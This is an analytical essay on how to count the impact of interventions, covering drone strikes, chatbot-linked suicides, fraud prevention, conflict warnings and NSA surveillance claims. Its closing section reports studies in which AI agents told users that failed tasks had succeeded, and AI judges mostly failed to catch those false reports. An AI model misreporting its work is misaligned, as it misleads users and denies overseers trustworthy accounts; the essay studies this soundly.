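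A city deciding whether to keep a product needs the "but for" number, with a clear statement of what everyone else would do. Shares are useful for other purposes, such as dividing a bonus or a damages award, or adding up tallies from several publishers without counting the same life twice. Before dividing the total, someone has to estimate it by comparing the actual outcome with what would have happened if none of the contributors had acted.

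### The drone and the refugee camp

The two alerts arrived together and did the same thing. The two causes differ more in an example from Beckers and colleagues, where a drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, because only the drone kills anyone. The drone has to choose between two neighbouring camps without knowing which one belongs to the refugees. If 100 people live in the refugee camp, they die whether or not the drone bombs it, so the "but for" effect of the bombing is zero.

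To avoid concluding that the drone did no harm, Beckers and colleagues use the method they applied to the car that steered into a fence, which is to hold some of the facts fixed while changing the action. Their reasoning for this kind of case, called late preemption, comes down to two rules:

- The refugees die if the drone bombs them or the rebels kill them.
- The rebels kill them if the rebels attack and the drone has not already done so.

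In fact the rebels killed nobody, because the bombing had already killed the refugees. If we hold the rebels' inaction fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees survive, so the bombing caused their deaths.

This imagined situation, in which the rebels attack and kill no one, is used to find out which of the two threats did the killing, not to predict what would have happened without the drone. If the only inputs to the Shapley value are the two threats and the number of deaths each would have caused, it assigns 50 deaths to the drone and 50 to the rebels, even though the rebels killed nobody. Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns the rebels 0 if the model records who struck first.

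The estimate of zero also depends on which options the drone had. If it could have bombed the rebels' camp instead, the refugees would have lived, so compared with that option the actual bombing's effect was 100 deaths. An impact tally should record the count of people the drone killed, 100, and list the effect separately for each baseline.

### Fractions that add up to more than 100 percent

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have several causes. The attributable fraction of a risk factor is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it. Because one case can depend on two risk factors, the fractions can add up to more than 100 percent.

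Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain this with a model of "sufficient causes". A sufficient cause is a complete set of conditions, called "component causes", that together produce the disease. It is often drawn as a pie, with each component as a slice. Removing any component prevents the cases that the sufficient cause would have produced.

Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, apply the model to a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 35 of whom develop a disease that smoking and asbestos can both cause. Of the 35 cases, 21 required both exposures, 9 required smoking but not asbestos, and 4 required asbestos but not smoking. Removing smoking would therefore prevent 30 cases, or 86 percent. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71 percent (the paper prints 61, which doesn't match its own fraction). The percentages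 add up to 157 because both include the 21 cases that required both exposures. Removing both exposures would prevent only 34 cases.

The measure is still useful. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* points out that health services have more options for tailoring prevention when causes overlap. Either a smoking campaign or a ban on asbestos would prevent the 21 joint cases, so a health service can choose the cheaper one.

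Researchers have also found ways to make the causes' shares add up to the total. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, divide the total according to a chosen order of causes. In the example, if smoking comes first, it gets 30 cases and asbestos gets the remaining 4. If asbestos comes first, it gets 25 and smoking gets 9. Averaging each cause's share across the two orders gives the Shapley values, which are 19.5 cases for smoking and 14.5 for asbestos.

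*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns a percentage to each set of causes that together produce a case, instead of to each individual cause. For the 35 cases, that would mean 26 percent from smoking without asbestos, 11 percent from asbestos without smoking, 60 percent from the two together and 3 percent from neither. These percentages add up to 100 without splitting any case between its causes.

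This last format would also suit impact tallies. A watch company and an ambulance service could jointly report that 200 rescues needed both the alert and the crew, and that 60 needed only the crew. Readers could then work out what would happen if either one were missing, which they couldn't do from a single figure for shared credit.

### The strike near Barisha

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find vehicles, people and other possible targets in video and images. Google worked on it first but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over. A person decides whether to attack, so Maven is not fully autonomous.

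One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, who were driving their friend Barakat home, and Barakat lost his right arm. He told NPR that they had just finished work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

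If nobody would have noticed the vehicle without Maven, then the detection, the commander's decision and the helicopter crews' actions were each necessary for the two men's deaths. The "but for" counts for these three causes add up to six deaths, while the Shapley value gives each cause two thirds of a death. But if the soldiers would have spotted the vehicle a minute later and treated it the same way, the software made no difference, like one of the two simultaneous alerts. The observers had missed the vehicle, which makes the first possibility more likely but does not rule out the second.

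None of these numbers identifies the mistake. A vehicle was there, so the detection was correct. If Barakat's account is right, the error was to treat the men inside as a threat. Accurate detection can therefore contribute to civilian deaths, so a high accuracy score for Maven would not show that it protects civilians.

Often nobody can tell whether the software was involved. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official said that Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that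 killed him was one of those the official had described. Without a record of which strikes used Maven, nobody can assign it a share of the responsibility for a death or the credit for a life saved.

### Civilian deaths before and after Maven

Because individual strikes reveal little, Shabibi also looked at totals. The Airwars version of the investigation, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), says Maven reached Somalia, where American forces had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab, in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures Airwars collected for The Intercept's report.

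| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths rose by 54. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the additional deaths reflect the increase in strikes, and about 19 reflect the increase in deaths per strike.

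The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker than the evidence that there were more of them. If the last row of the table means about 9 strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The underlying reports also vary in quality. An earlier version of the Somalia data, described in The Intercept (2020), included 61 events since 2007 in which American action had allegedly harmed civilians. For 31 of these, either the US military's Africa Command had confirmed the event or the evidence was rated "fair".

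This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as Tampa General's, because other things changed besides the software. According to The War Horse, President Trump issued a directive in March 2017 that declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", giving commanders more freedom to carry out strikes. The earlier rules, according to Bot Mutiny, had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

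The looser rules took effect about eight months before Maven arrived in December 2017. An analyst could compare those eight months with the period after Maven arrived, since the same rules applied in both. That would be a fairer comparison, although eight months may include too few strikes to give a clear result. The analyst could also look for a country where the rules changed at the same time but Maven arrived later.

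Even with a good comparison, evaluators would have to decide how to treat the number of strikes. One of Maven's purposes is to find more targets faster. Airwars reports an official's claim that 20 people using Maven and Palantir's software outperformed a targeting team of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If Maven led to more strikes, deaths per strike leaves out part of its effect. Software that halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes would increase total civilian deaths by half. But if commanders would have ordered the extra strikes anyway, deaths per strike is the better measure.

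Supporters of the software argue that it protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny. The research organisation CNA makes a more general case in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, where it starts from several thousand real incidents and asks which of the problems behind them AI could help solve. In a hypothetical case, software might spot a family that a tired analyst had overlooked near a target, and the commander might call off the strike.

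Airwars' data would not include that rescue, because they cover only alleged strikes. So Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the same figures cannot show that it increased harm either. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. The military could make the question answerable by logging what the software flagged, what people had already noticed, and which strikes commanders called off as a result.

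### Deaths by suicide after conversations with chatbots

Families suing chatbot companies also make a "but for" claim, about a single death. *Adam Raine called ChatGPT his 'only friend.'* (Tuquero, 2025) describes the best-known case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, came to confide in it, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and helped him plan his death. Seven other parties sued OpenAI in November 2025 over suicides and other mental health emergencies. Character Technologies faces a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy. The cases were pending in December 2025.

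Character Technologies denies the allegations against it. OpenAI calls Adam's death a tragedy but denies responsibility. It argues that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke terms that prohibit using it for self-harm, and that the lawsuit quotes his conversations selectively. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

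The argument about earlier risk factors could mean that Adam would have died even without the chatbot, which would make the "but for" claim false, or only that he was already vulnerable, which is compatible with the family's claim. In Rothman and Greenland's model, vulnerability and a harmful conversation can combine to cause a death, just as asbestos and smoking can both contribute to one person's illness.

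The figure of 100 referrals counts messages and does not measure whether any of them helped. The family's lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, replies that the company is trying to shift liability and that the chatbot encouraged Adam on the night he died. Even a complete transcript would not settle whether Adam would have died without the chatbot, although it could make one answer much more likely than the other.

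Dividing the death into shares would not help a court much. With the Shapley value, OpenAI's share would shrink with every additional necessary cause its lawyers could name. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame is closer to what the lawsuits dispute, because it depends on what someone knew before acting. This is the person's expected degree of responsibility, given their beliefs. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, that one has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

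Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care less about what someone believed than about what they should have known. OpenAI had evidence before Adam's death that some users were forming emotional bonds with its more human-like chatbot. It has acknowledged that some of its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. According to the lawsuit, Adam was spending about four hours a day on ChatGPT by March. How much blame this implies depends on what the company knew, or should have found out, by then.

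### What population data could add

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Tuquero calculates that this is about 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. The estimate measures how many vulnerable people the chatbot reaches, which matters because the effect of one component cause depends on how common the others are. But it does not measure whether the conversations make people more or less safe. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so their death rate would be higher than other users' even if the chatbot had no effect.

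Many users would die by suicide even if chatbots did not exist. At an illustrative rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 800 million users would have 80,000 suicides a year. If chatbots raised or lowered that rate by 1 percent, they would cause or prevent a net 800 deaths a year. That would be a large effect, but ordinary year-to-year changes in national statistics could easily hide it. So neither the small number of lawsuits nor a flat national suicide rate would show that the effect is small.

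A better study would compare similar groups of people using different versions of a chatbot. Suppose 15 users of one version died when researchers expected 10. The 5 extra deaths would be a net effect, so, as with the hospital's treatments, the chatbot could have caused 8 deaths and prevented 3.

Companies regularly change their safeguards, and they can use those changes to make such comparisons. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and has been gradually rolling out a system that predicts whether a user is under 18. A company could introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and compare them with users still waiting for it. At 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, the study would need to follow about 3.5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. Few medical trials could recruit that many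 people, but the number is less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Counting the deaths would be harder. A chatbot company can see that someone has stopped using an account but not why, so researchers would have to match accounts to death records without exposing private conversations. They would also need to decide in advance when to end the study, because withholding a safeguard that clearly works would put people at risk.

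## Counting losses avoided and conflicts prevented

Estimates of losses avoided and conflicts prevented have to allow for what people do after someone stops them, because fraud and war are deliberate. A thief whose payment fails can try another bank, and an army that loses the advantage of surprise on one border can attack across a different one. Estimates of avoided crashes with Waymo cars don't need this adjustment, because road crashes are accidents.

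### From payments blocked to losses avoided

Suppose a bank's AI system blocks $100 million of payments in a year, and the bank reports $100 million of losses avoided. Later checks show that only 60 percent of the blocked money was fraudulent. The bank's other controls, such as staff who phone customers about unusual transfers, would have stopped 30 percent of the fraud anyway. Thieves make up for a quarter of the rest by stealing from someone else.

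| | Deducted | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | | $100 million |
| Legitimate payments | $40 million | $60 million |
| Fraud that other controls would have stopped | $18 million | $42 million |
| Fraud that moved to other targets | $10.5 million | $31.5 million |

The bank and its customers are $42 million better off, but other people lose $10.5 million, so the public as a whole gains only $31.5 million. Either number can be right, provided that whoever reports it states whose losses it counts.

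The calculation multiplies the three percentages (0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.315), so errors in them compound. If all three were ten percentage points too high, the correct figure would be $19.5 million, and if they were all ten points too low, it would be $47.6 million.

The table also leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking $40 million of legitimate payments. If each blocked payment costs the customer 2 percent of its value in delays and phone calls, the total is $0.8 million. If the average is 20 percent, because some people lose a house purchase or can't pay their staff on time, the total is $8 million and the net benefit falls to $23.5 million.

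Even the $100 million may be misleading. A thief who tries five times to take the same $10,000 adds $50,000 to the blocked total, although the account held only $10,000. On the other hand, some thieves may hear that the bank is a hard target and never try, and the total leaves out the fraud they would have committed.

A bank could measure much of this by exempting a random 1 percent of the payments that the system would block, leaving them to the older controls, and recording how much money it loses on them. In the invented case, the exempted payments would be worth $1 million and the bank would lose about $420,000 of it, which implies about $42 million for the whole year. This experiment would not show how much fraud moved elsewhere, because measuring that would require data from other banks.

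### What the US Treasury counts

The US Treasury started using AI against check fraud at the beginning of fiscal 2023, which ended in September 2023. It credits the new process with recovering over $375 million that year (*Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*). For fiscal 2024, it announced that it had prevented and recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments, up from $652.7 million the year before (Government Executive, 2024). Improper payments are those the government should not have made or made in the wrong amount, and many are mistakes rather than fraud.

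CDO Magazine credits AI with the whole $4 billion, but its own list of the parts credits machine learning only with the check fraud:

| Activity, fiscal 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Identifying high-risk transactions | $2.5 billion prevented |
| Finding check fraud faster with machine learning | $1 billion recovered |
| Wider risk-based screening | $500 million prevented |
| Changes to the payment schedule | $180 million prevented |

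Other activities on the list may also use AI, but outsiders have little information about which ones do. According to The Hill's *Treasury Department uses AI to recover $1 billion in fraud*, the department declined to give specific examples because of the nature of the operations.

The $1 billion is money recovered, which is different from a loss avoided. According to the Federal Reserve's *Treasury Check Reclamation*, the Treasury recovers money paid on a bad check by obtaining a refund from the bank that presented it. If the thief's money is still in an account at that bank, the bank can take it back and the thief gets nothing. If the thief has already withdrawn it, the bank bears the loss. The Treasury is equally well off in both cases, but only the first reduces the amount stolen. The AI process has the advantage of faster detection, which should make the first case more common, but the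 announcement of the $375 million gives no figure for how often that case occurred.

The Treasury can also get refunds from banks without AI. It describes its software as "strengthening and expediting" recoveries, so it would presumably have recovered some of the money without it. Check fraud has risen too, by 385 percent nationwide since the pandemic, according to the Treasury. If a department recovers half of $200 million in stolen checks one year and half of $1 billion a few years later, its recoveries grow from $100 million to $500 million without any improvement in its methods.

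The Treasury's totals are also hard to reconcile. According to Government Executive, the $652.7 million for fiscal 2023 included $346.2 million in recovered payments, but the department said it had recovered $375 million with AI alone. For 2024, the department first announced over $4 billion, but Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees, puts the figure at $7 billion.

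The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the Treasury that makes federal payments, claims to have prevented or recovered 1.2 million improper payments, worth $11.5 billion, in fiscal 2025. The claim appears in its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, which also lists the 2025 counts as "pending". For 2024, it lists 1,080,576 potential improper payments prevented and 116,787 recovered, which add up to just under 1.2 million. The two years' counts may happen to be similar, or the Bureau may have combined the 2024 count with a 2025 dollar amount.

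Check-fraud software did not produce most of the growth. Miskell (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *Statement of Renata Miskell* that the Treasury had prevented and recovered over $1.9 billion in check fraud in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined. About $1 billion of that came in 2024, which leaves roughly $0.9 billion for 2025, or 8 percent of the $11.5 billion.

The Bureau aims to prevent about 2.2 million potential improper payments in fiscal 2026. It could miss this target if better controls discouraged people from submitting false claims, because there would be fewer improper payments to stop.

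### What official reviewers found

Some of the Treasury's total comes from Do Not Pay, a system that compares the people and companies due to receive federal money with databases of deaths, debts and banned contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) explains that after a match, an official at the agency that owes the money still has to decide whether to pay. The payment often turns out to be proper. The Department of Defense reported that most of its matches were false positives and that it had historically judged every flagged payment to be proper, so its count of "potential improper payments" could be high even if none were actually improper.

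The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the Treasury allows for such cases in its count. It also found that the Treasury had repeatedly changed its performance measures, which makes it hard to compare years. Of the 48 agencies that reported using Do Not Pay, 15 said it was not effective at preventing their improper payments.

Several organisations may also be counting the same money. In fiscal 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services reported that screening through Do Not Pay had prevented $2.6 billion in payments by its Medicare and Medicaid agency. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which helps run Do Not Pay, reported identifying $2.82 billion in "improper and stopped payments". If those two amounts and the Treasury's $2.5 billion from high-risk transactions overlap, adding them up would count some payments two or three times.

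An earlier audit, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Performance Metric Policy Needed for the Fiscal Service* (2020), found that the Treasury often lacked the information to calculate losses avoided. It examined a service that searches agencies' payment data for suspicious patterns. The service measured the number and types of its projects but not the dollar value of improper payments prevented. Agencies had given feedback on fewer than half of the completed projects, so the analysts often did not learn whether the payments they had flagged were improper. After the audit's fieldwork, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service drafted agreements that require agencies to report the number and value of improper payments.

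The Treasury has documented one part of its tally better. In December 2023, Do Not Pay gained temporary access to the Social Security Administration's full file of deaths, which includes state records missing from the public version. *Social Security Death Data* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes the Treasury's calculation for 2024. The Treasury used payments that agencies had confirmed as improper, results from its own data analysis, and agencies' feedback to calculate a benefit of $113.5 million and a cost of $4.6 million.

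The right baseline is the public file, which the Treasury already had. Matches rose by 174 percent with the full file. If the $113.5 million covers all matches, and the old ones were worth as much on average as the new, the public file would have caught about $41 million of it. The full file would then have added about $72 million, nearly 16 times its cost. The claim that the data paid for themselves therefore still holds after this fairly large correction, although GAO described the Treasury's estimate without testing it.

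National totals can't show whether the larger claims are right. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports that agencies' estimated improper payments rose by $24 billion to about $186 billion in fiscal 2025, the same year the Treasury claimed to have prevented or recovered $11.5 billion. The total might have been even higher without the Treasury's work, so the rise doesn't refute its claim.

### Forty warnings and no wars

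Wars are much rarer than fraudulent payments, so their prevention is harder to measure. Suppose an AI system warns diplomats of 40 crises in a year, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming a war if nobody acts. The diplomats respond to every warning and no war breaks out. The system's operator reports 40 wars prevented, although only two would have been expected on average if nobody had acted.

Without the warnings, the expected number of wars was 40 × 0.05 = 2. Even if every warning worked perfectly, the expected number prevented is therefore 2, not 40, because most of the crises would have ended peacefully anyway. The true number could be higher by chance, since 40 such crises would produce five or more wars about 5 percent of the time, but nobody can tell from a peaceful year whether that would have happened.

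The warnings may not have prevented any wars. If the crises are independent, the chance that all 40 would have passed without a war anyway is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent.

If the warnings had halved the risk in each crisis, the chance of a year without wars would have been 36 percent, which is 2.8 times the chance if they had done nothing. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability that the warnings halved the risk at 74 percent. That is some evidence for the system, but it leaves plenty of room for doubt. With a 5 percent risk of war in each crisis, it would take 59 warnings without a war before the chance of such a run by luck alone fell below 5 percent.

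The result depends heavily on the assumed risk:

| Risk of war in each crisis | Wars expected without warnings | Chance of no wars if the warnings do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.4 | 67 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 | 13 percent |
| 10 percent | 4 | 1.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 8 | 0.01 percent |

An operator who assumes that each warning concerned a 20 percent risk of war can claim that the warnings prevented eight wars and that the peace was not luck. If the risk was 1 percent, the same warnings prevented less than half a war on average, and peace was the most likely outcome even without them.

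Repeated warnings about the same crisis weaken the claim. If the 40 warnings concerned only ten crises, the expected number of wars without any help would be 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be 60 percent.

### How good the forecasts are

The assumed risk usually has to come from a forecast. The standard public one is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which predicts deaths from conflict by country and by square on a map grid. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) calls it the best open-source benchmark and compares it with the ShapeFinder model along the Kenya–Somalia border. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted 19 squares with more than seven deaths each and ShapeFinder predicted 8, while the actual number of such squares was 7.

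If an agency had sent mediators to the whole border area, it could have reported preventing serious violence in 12 squares using VIEWS as the baseline, but in only one using ShapeFinder. It could have made either claim even if the mediators had achieved nothing.

The paper uses this example to illustrate overprediction, so the example doesn't show how wrong VIEWS usually is. But the cause of the error matters for impact claims. The forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. If violence dies down by itself, measuring impact against such a baseline will credit the drop to whoever happened to intervene.

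Forecasts can also predict the continuation of existing wars well without predicting new ones well. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tests a newer model against VIEWS on data from August 2024 to July 2025. In those 12 months, 77 countries had at least one death from conflict, and six had more than 10,000: Ukraine, Israel (including Palestine), the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Russia and Mexico. All six had suffered serious violence before the period began, so a forecaster who repeated the previous year's list would have included them. Counting the wars prevented requires estimating the risk of war in places that are still at peace, where last year's deaths are a much weaker guide.

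Checking such a risk takes a lot of data. Researchers would need about 500 crises without intervention to have an 80 percent chance of telling a true risk of 5 percent from one of 2.5 percent. At the lower risk, the operator could claim to have prevented only half as many wars.

### How people react to a warning

Even when the forecast of the risk is accurate, the measured benefit of a warning depends on the period counted. Suppose diplomats respond to a warning by arranging a truce, and the war starts 18 months later. A one-year tally would count this as a war prevented. The 18 months of peace are a real benefit, unless both armies use the time to rearm and the later war kills more people. Counting deaths over several years would capture both possibilities, but the longer the period, the more other events affect the result.

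Violence can move elsewhere, as fraud does. If a government reinforces its northern border after a warning and rebels attack in the south instead, the warning looks successful in a count of northern attacks but not in a national count.

A warning of invasion might start a war. The government that receives it may call up its reserves, and its neighbour may take this as preparation for an attack and strike first. The forecast would then look accurate even though the warning had caused the war. If the neighbour had instead been planning an invasion and cancelled it because it had lost the advantage of surprise, the warning would have worked but would look like a false alarm. An operator therefore can't measure impact by accuracy, or count every false alarm as a war prevented.

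### What studies of UN peacekeeping do about selection

Another difficulty in studying UN peacekeeping is that peacekeepers aren't sent to countries at random. If they go to the most dangerous places, their work can look harmful. Suppose ten countries each have a 50 percent risk of war and ten others each have a 10 percent risk. Peacekeepers go to the first ten and cut the risk there to 30 percent. On average, three of those ten countries will have a war, compared with one of the other ten. A simple comparison would suggest that peacekeepers triple the risk of war, when they actually prevent an average of two wars.

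The bias can also go the other way. Inkstick raises the possibility that warring parties invite peacekeepers when they already expect violence to fall. A simple comparison would then credit the peacekeepers with a decline that would have happened without them.

One remedy is matching, in which researchers compare conflicts that had peacekeepers with similar ones that didn't. In one such analysis, UN troops and police were associated with fewer killings of civilians by rebels, while peacekeepers from regional organisations had no observable effect. The results were similar before and after matching, which is reassuring about the differences the researchers measured. But matching can't correct for anything they didn't measure, such as a rebel leader's private willingness to make peace.

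*The Promise of Peacekeeping* (2020), by Allison Carnegie and Christopher Mikulaschek, uses a natural experiment instead. African countries take turns on the UN Security Council, which decides where peacekeepers go. The rotation doesn't depend on how any war is developing, but it changes which governments can influence deployments, so some wars get more peacekeepers for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are.

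The calculation divides one difference by another:

effect per peacekeeper = change in civilian deaths ÷ change in number of peacekeepers,

where both changes are those that go with the rotation. As an invented example, suppose that wars favoured by the current members get 1,000 more peacekeepers on average and have 50 fewer civilian deaths. The estimate is then 5 deaths avoided per 100 additional peacekeepers.

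This works only if the rotation affects civilian deaths through peacekeepers alone. If council members also secure more aid or diplomatic attention for the countries they favour, the formula attributes the effects of those to peacekeepers too. The estimate also applies only to peacekeepers whose deployment depends on who sits on the council, so it is weak evidence about missions that every council would have sent. Carnegie and Mikulaschek's results support the earlier finding that peacekeepers protect civilians, and make it less likely that selection alone explains that finding.

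Researchers have also estimated how many wars peacekeeping prevents. *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes a simulation in which the UN stops all peacekeeping from 2001. In that simulation, three to four more countries were in major conflict in 2013 than actually were. The researchers also estimate that for every major conflict the UN reduces to a minor one, another conflict ends.

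The simulation uses a statistical model of past conflicts, so any selection bias in the model also biases its results. PRIO cites Sierra Leone in support, where violence fell sharply after UN peacekeepers arrived in 1999 and the war ended three years later. But this before-and-after comparison can't separate the peacekeepers' effect from that of the British troops who intervened in 2000.

The PRIO estimate is still a useful yardstick for claims about AI. It covers every UN mission over more than a decade, involving tens of thousands of troops. If a company claims its software prevented 40 wars in a year, its figure is roughly ten times as large. The units differ, because PRIO counts countries at war in a single year and the company counts wars that never began, but a claim that much larger needs very strong evidence.

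### The 54 terrorist plots

In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that its surveillance had helped thwart dozens of terrorist plots. According to The Week's *Is the NSA's data snooping actually effective?*, he and others often put the number at 54.

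Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who had followed the programme closely, replied that they had seen no evidence that the phone records had produced any "uniquely valuable intelligence". They said the government seemed to have used other means to uncover the plots Alexander described.

The number 54 combined cases from two programmes. One collected the phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, and the other collected the emails and calls of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The phone records played some part in only 12 of the 54 cases. Some of the 54 involved people sending money or other support to terrorist groups rather than plots.

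The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, investigated the phone records programme and had access to classified briefings. Its chairman told Congress that the board had published its report on January 23, 2014 (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). According to the board's summary, reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), the government intended the programme to find communications among known and unknown terrorism suspects.

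According to Courthouse News, the board found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme had clearly changed the outcome. It also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. It recommended that the government end the programme.

The board did find the records somewhat useful. They gave investigators more leads about the contacts of known suspects, although these largely duplicated what the FBI was finding on its own. The records also helped show that certain foreign plots had no connection to the United States, which let investigators concentrate on other threats.

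The closest case to a success was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The phone records had arguably helped to identify him, but he was not planning an attack. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama had similarly found that information from the programme was not essential to preventing attacks, and that the government could readily have obtained it in time with conventional court orders.

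Intelligence officials conceded part of this. In July 2013, the NSA's deputy director, Chris Inglis, told the Senate that one case, Moalin's, came close to passing a "but for" test. But they rejected the idea that thwarted plots were the only measure of success. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, argued that the programme also gave valuable reassurance when a search turned up no domestic connection. Two of the board's five members dissented from its recommendation to end the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a programme could be worth keeping even if it had not yet been key to stopping an unknown attack.

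Brand's argument has some force, because the programme had been running under court orders for only about seven years. A programme that is decisive once every ten years on average has a 50 percent chance of producing no decisive case in seven. The board's findings therefore don't prove that the phone records would never have stopped an attack. But this is a case for the programme as insurance, whereas the officials who cited the 54 cases had claimed it had already helped to stop dozens of plots.

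In July 2014, the board reported on the collection of foreigners' communications under Section 702 and judged that programme much more valuable than the phone records programme. Some of the 54 cases may well have been real successes for Section 702. Officials had cited a single total for both programmes, which gave the phone records credit for results that came mainly from the other programme.

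## Why a system's own account of its impact is weak evidence

The figure of 54 terrorist plots came from the agency that ran the surveillance, and investigators needed access to secret records to establish how little the phone data had contributed. AI agents now write similar accounts of their own work. Some of their claims are easy to check, such as whether a refund went through, and researchers have used these to measure how reliable the reports are.

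### Claims that a record can contradict

Advani's study of false successes covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of these conversations, 1,730 ended in failure. Agents reported nearly half of their failures as successes in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

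Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of its kind in the data and may differ from the rest in other ways.

A customer doesn't know whether the task has failed, so the useful figure is how often a report of success is true. Advani's counts imply the following:

| Domain | Tasks that succeeded | Failures reported as successes | Reported successes that were real |
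|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | 89% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | 3% | over 99% |

The last column assumes that agents always reported success when they succeeded, and it excludes ambiguous closing messages. Before reading the agent's message, an airline customer could expect a 78 percent chance that the task had succeeded. A message reporting success raises that to 89 percent, so it is some evidence, but about one such message in nine is false.

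GPT-5.2 reported 13 percent of its failures as successes, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking reported 79 percent, although it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, the Qwen model tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found an even higher rate, 76 percent of failures, in a benchmark of personal apps for email, payments and music. That figure is weak evidence about current systems because the models tested were much older, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and because it covers only runs in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure.

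Asking another AI to read the transcript helped little. Given one false success and one real success from the customer-service tasks, the best of five AI judges picked the false one as more suspicious 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and giving them the full task specification made no real difference.

In another test, a developer ran two browser agents 160 times on four small tasks and checked the state of the web page after each run. The agents failed 91 times while reporting success and never reported a failure, so their reports gave no information about which runs had worked. But when the developer caused a more obvious failure by breaking the login session halfway through, one of the models reported it in 18 of 20 runs.

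Guo and colleagues studied what agents do when success is impossible. They disabled tools or asked for documents that didn't exist, then compared the agent's final report R with τ, the full record of what it had done. If Φ is 1 when a task looks successful and 0 when it doesn't, and g is the user's goal, the agent has misled the user whenever

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

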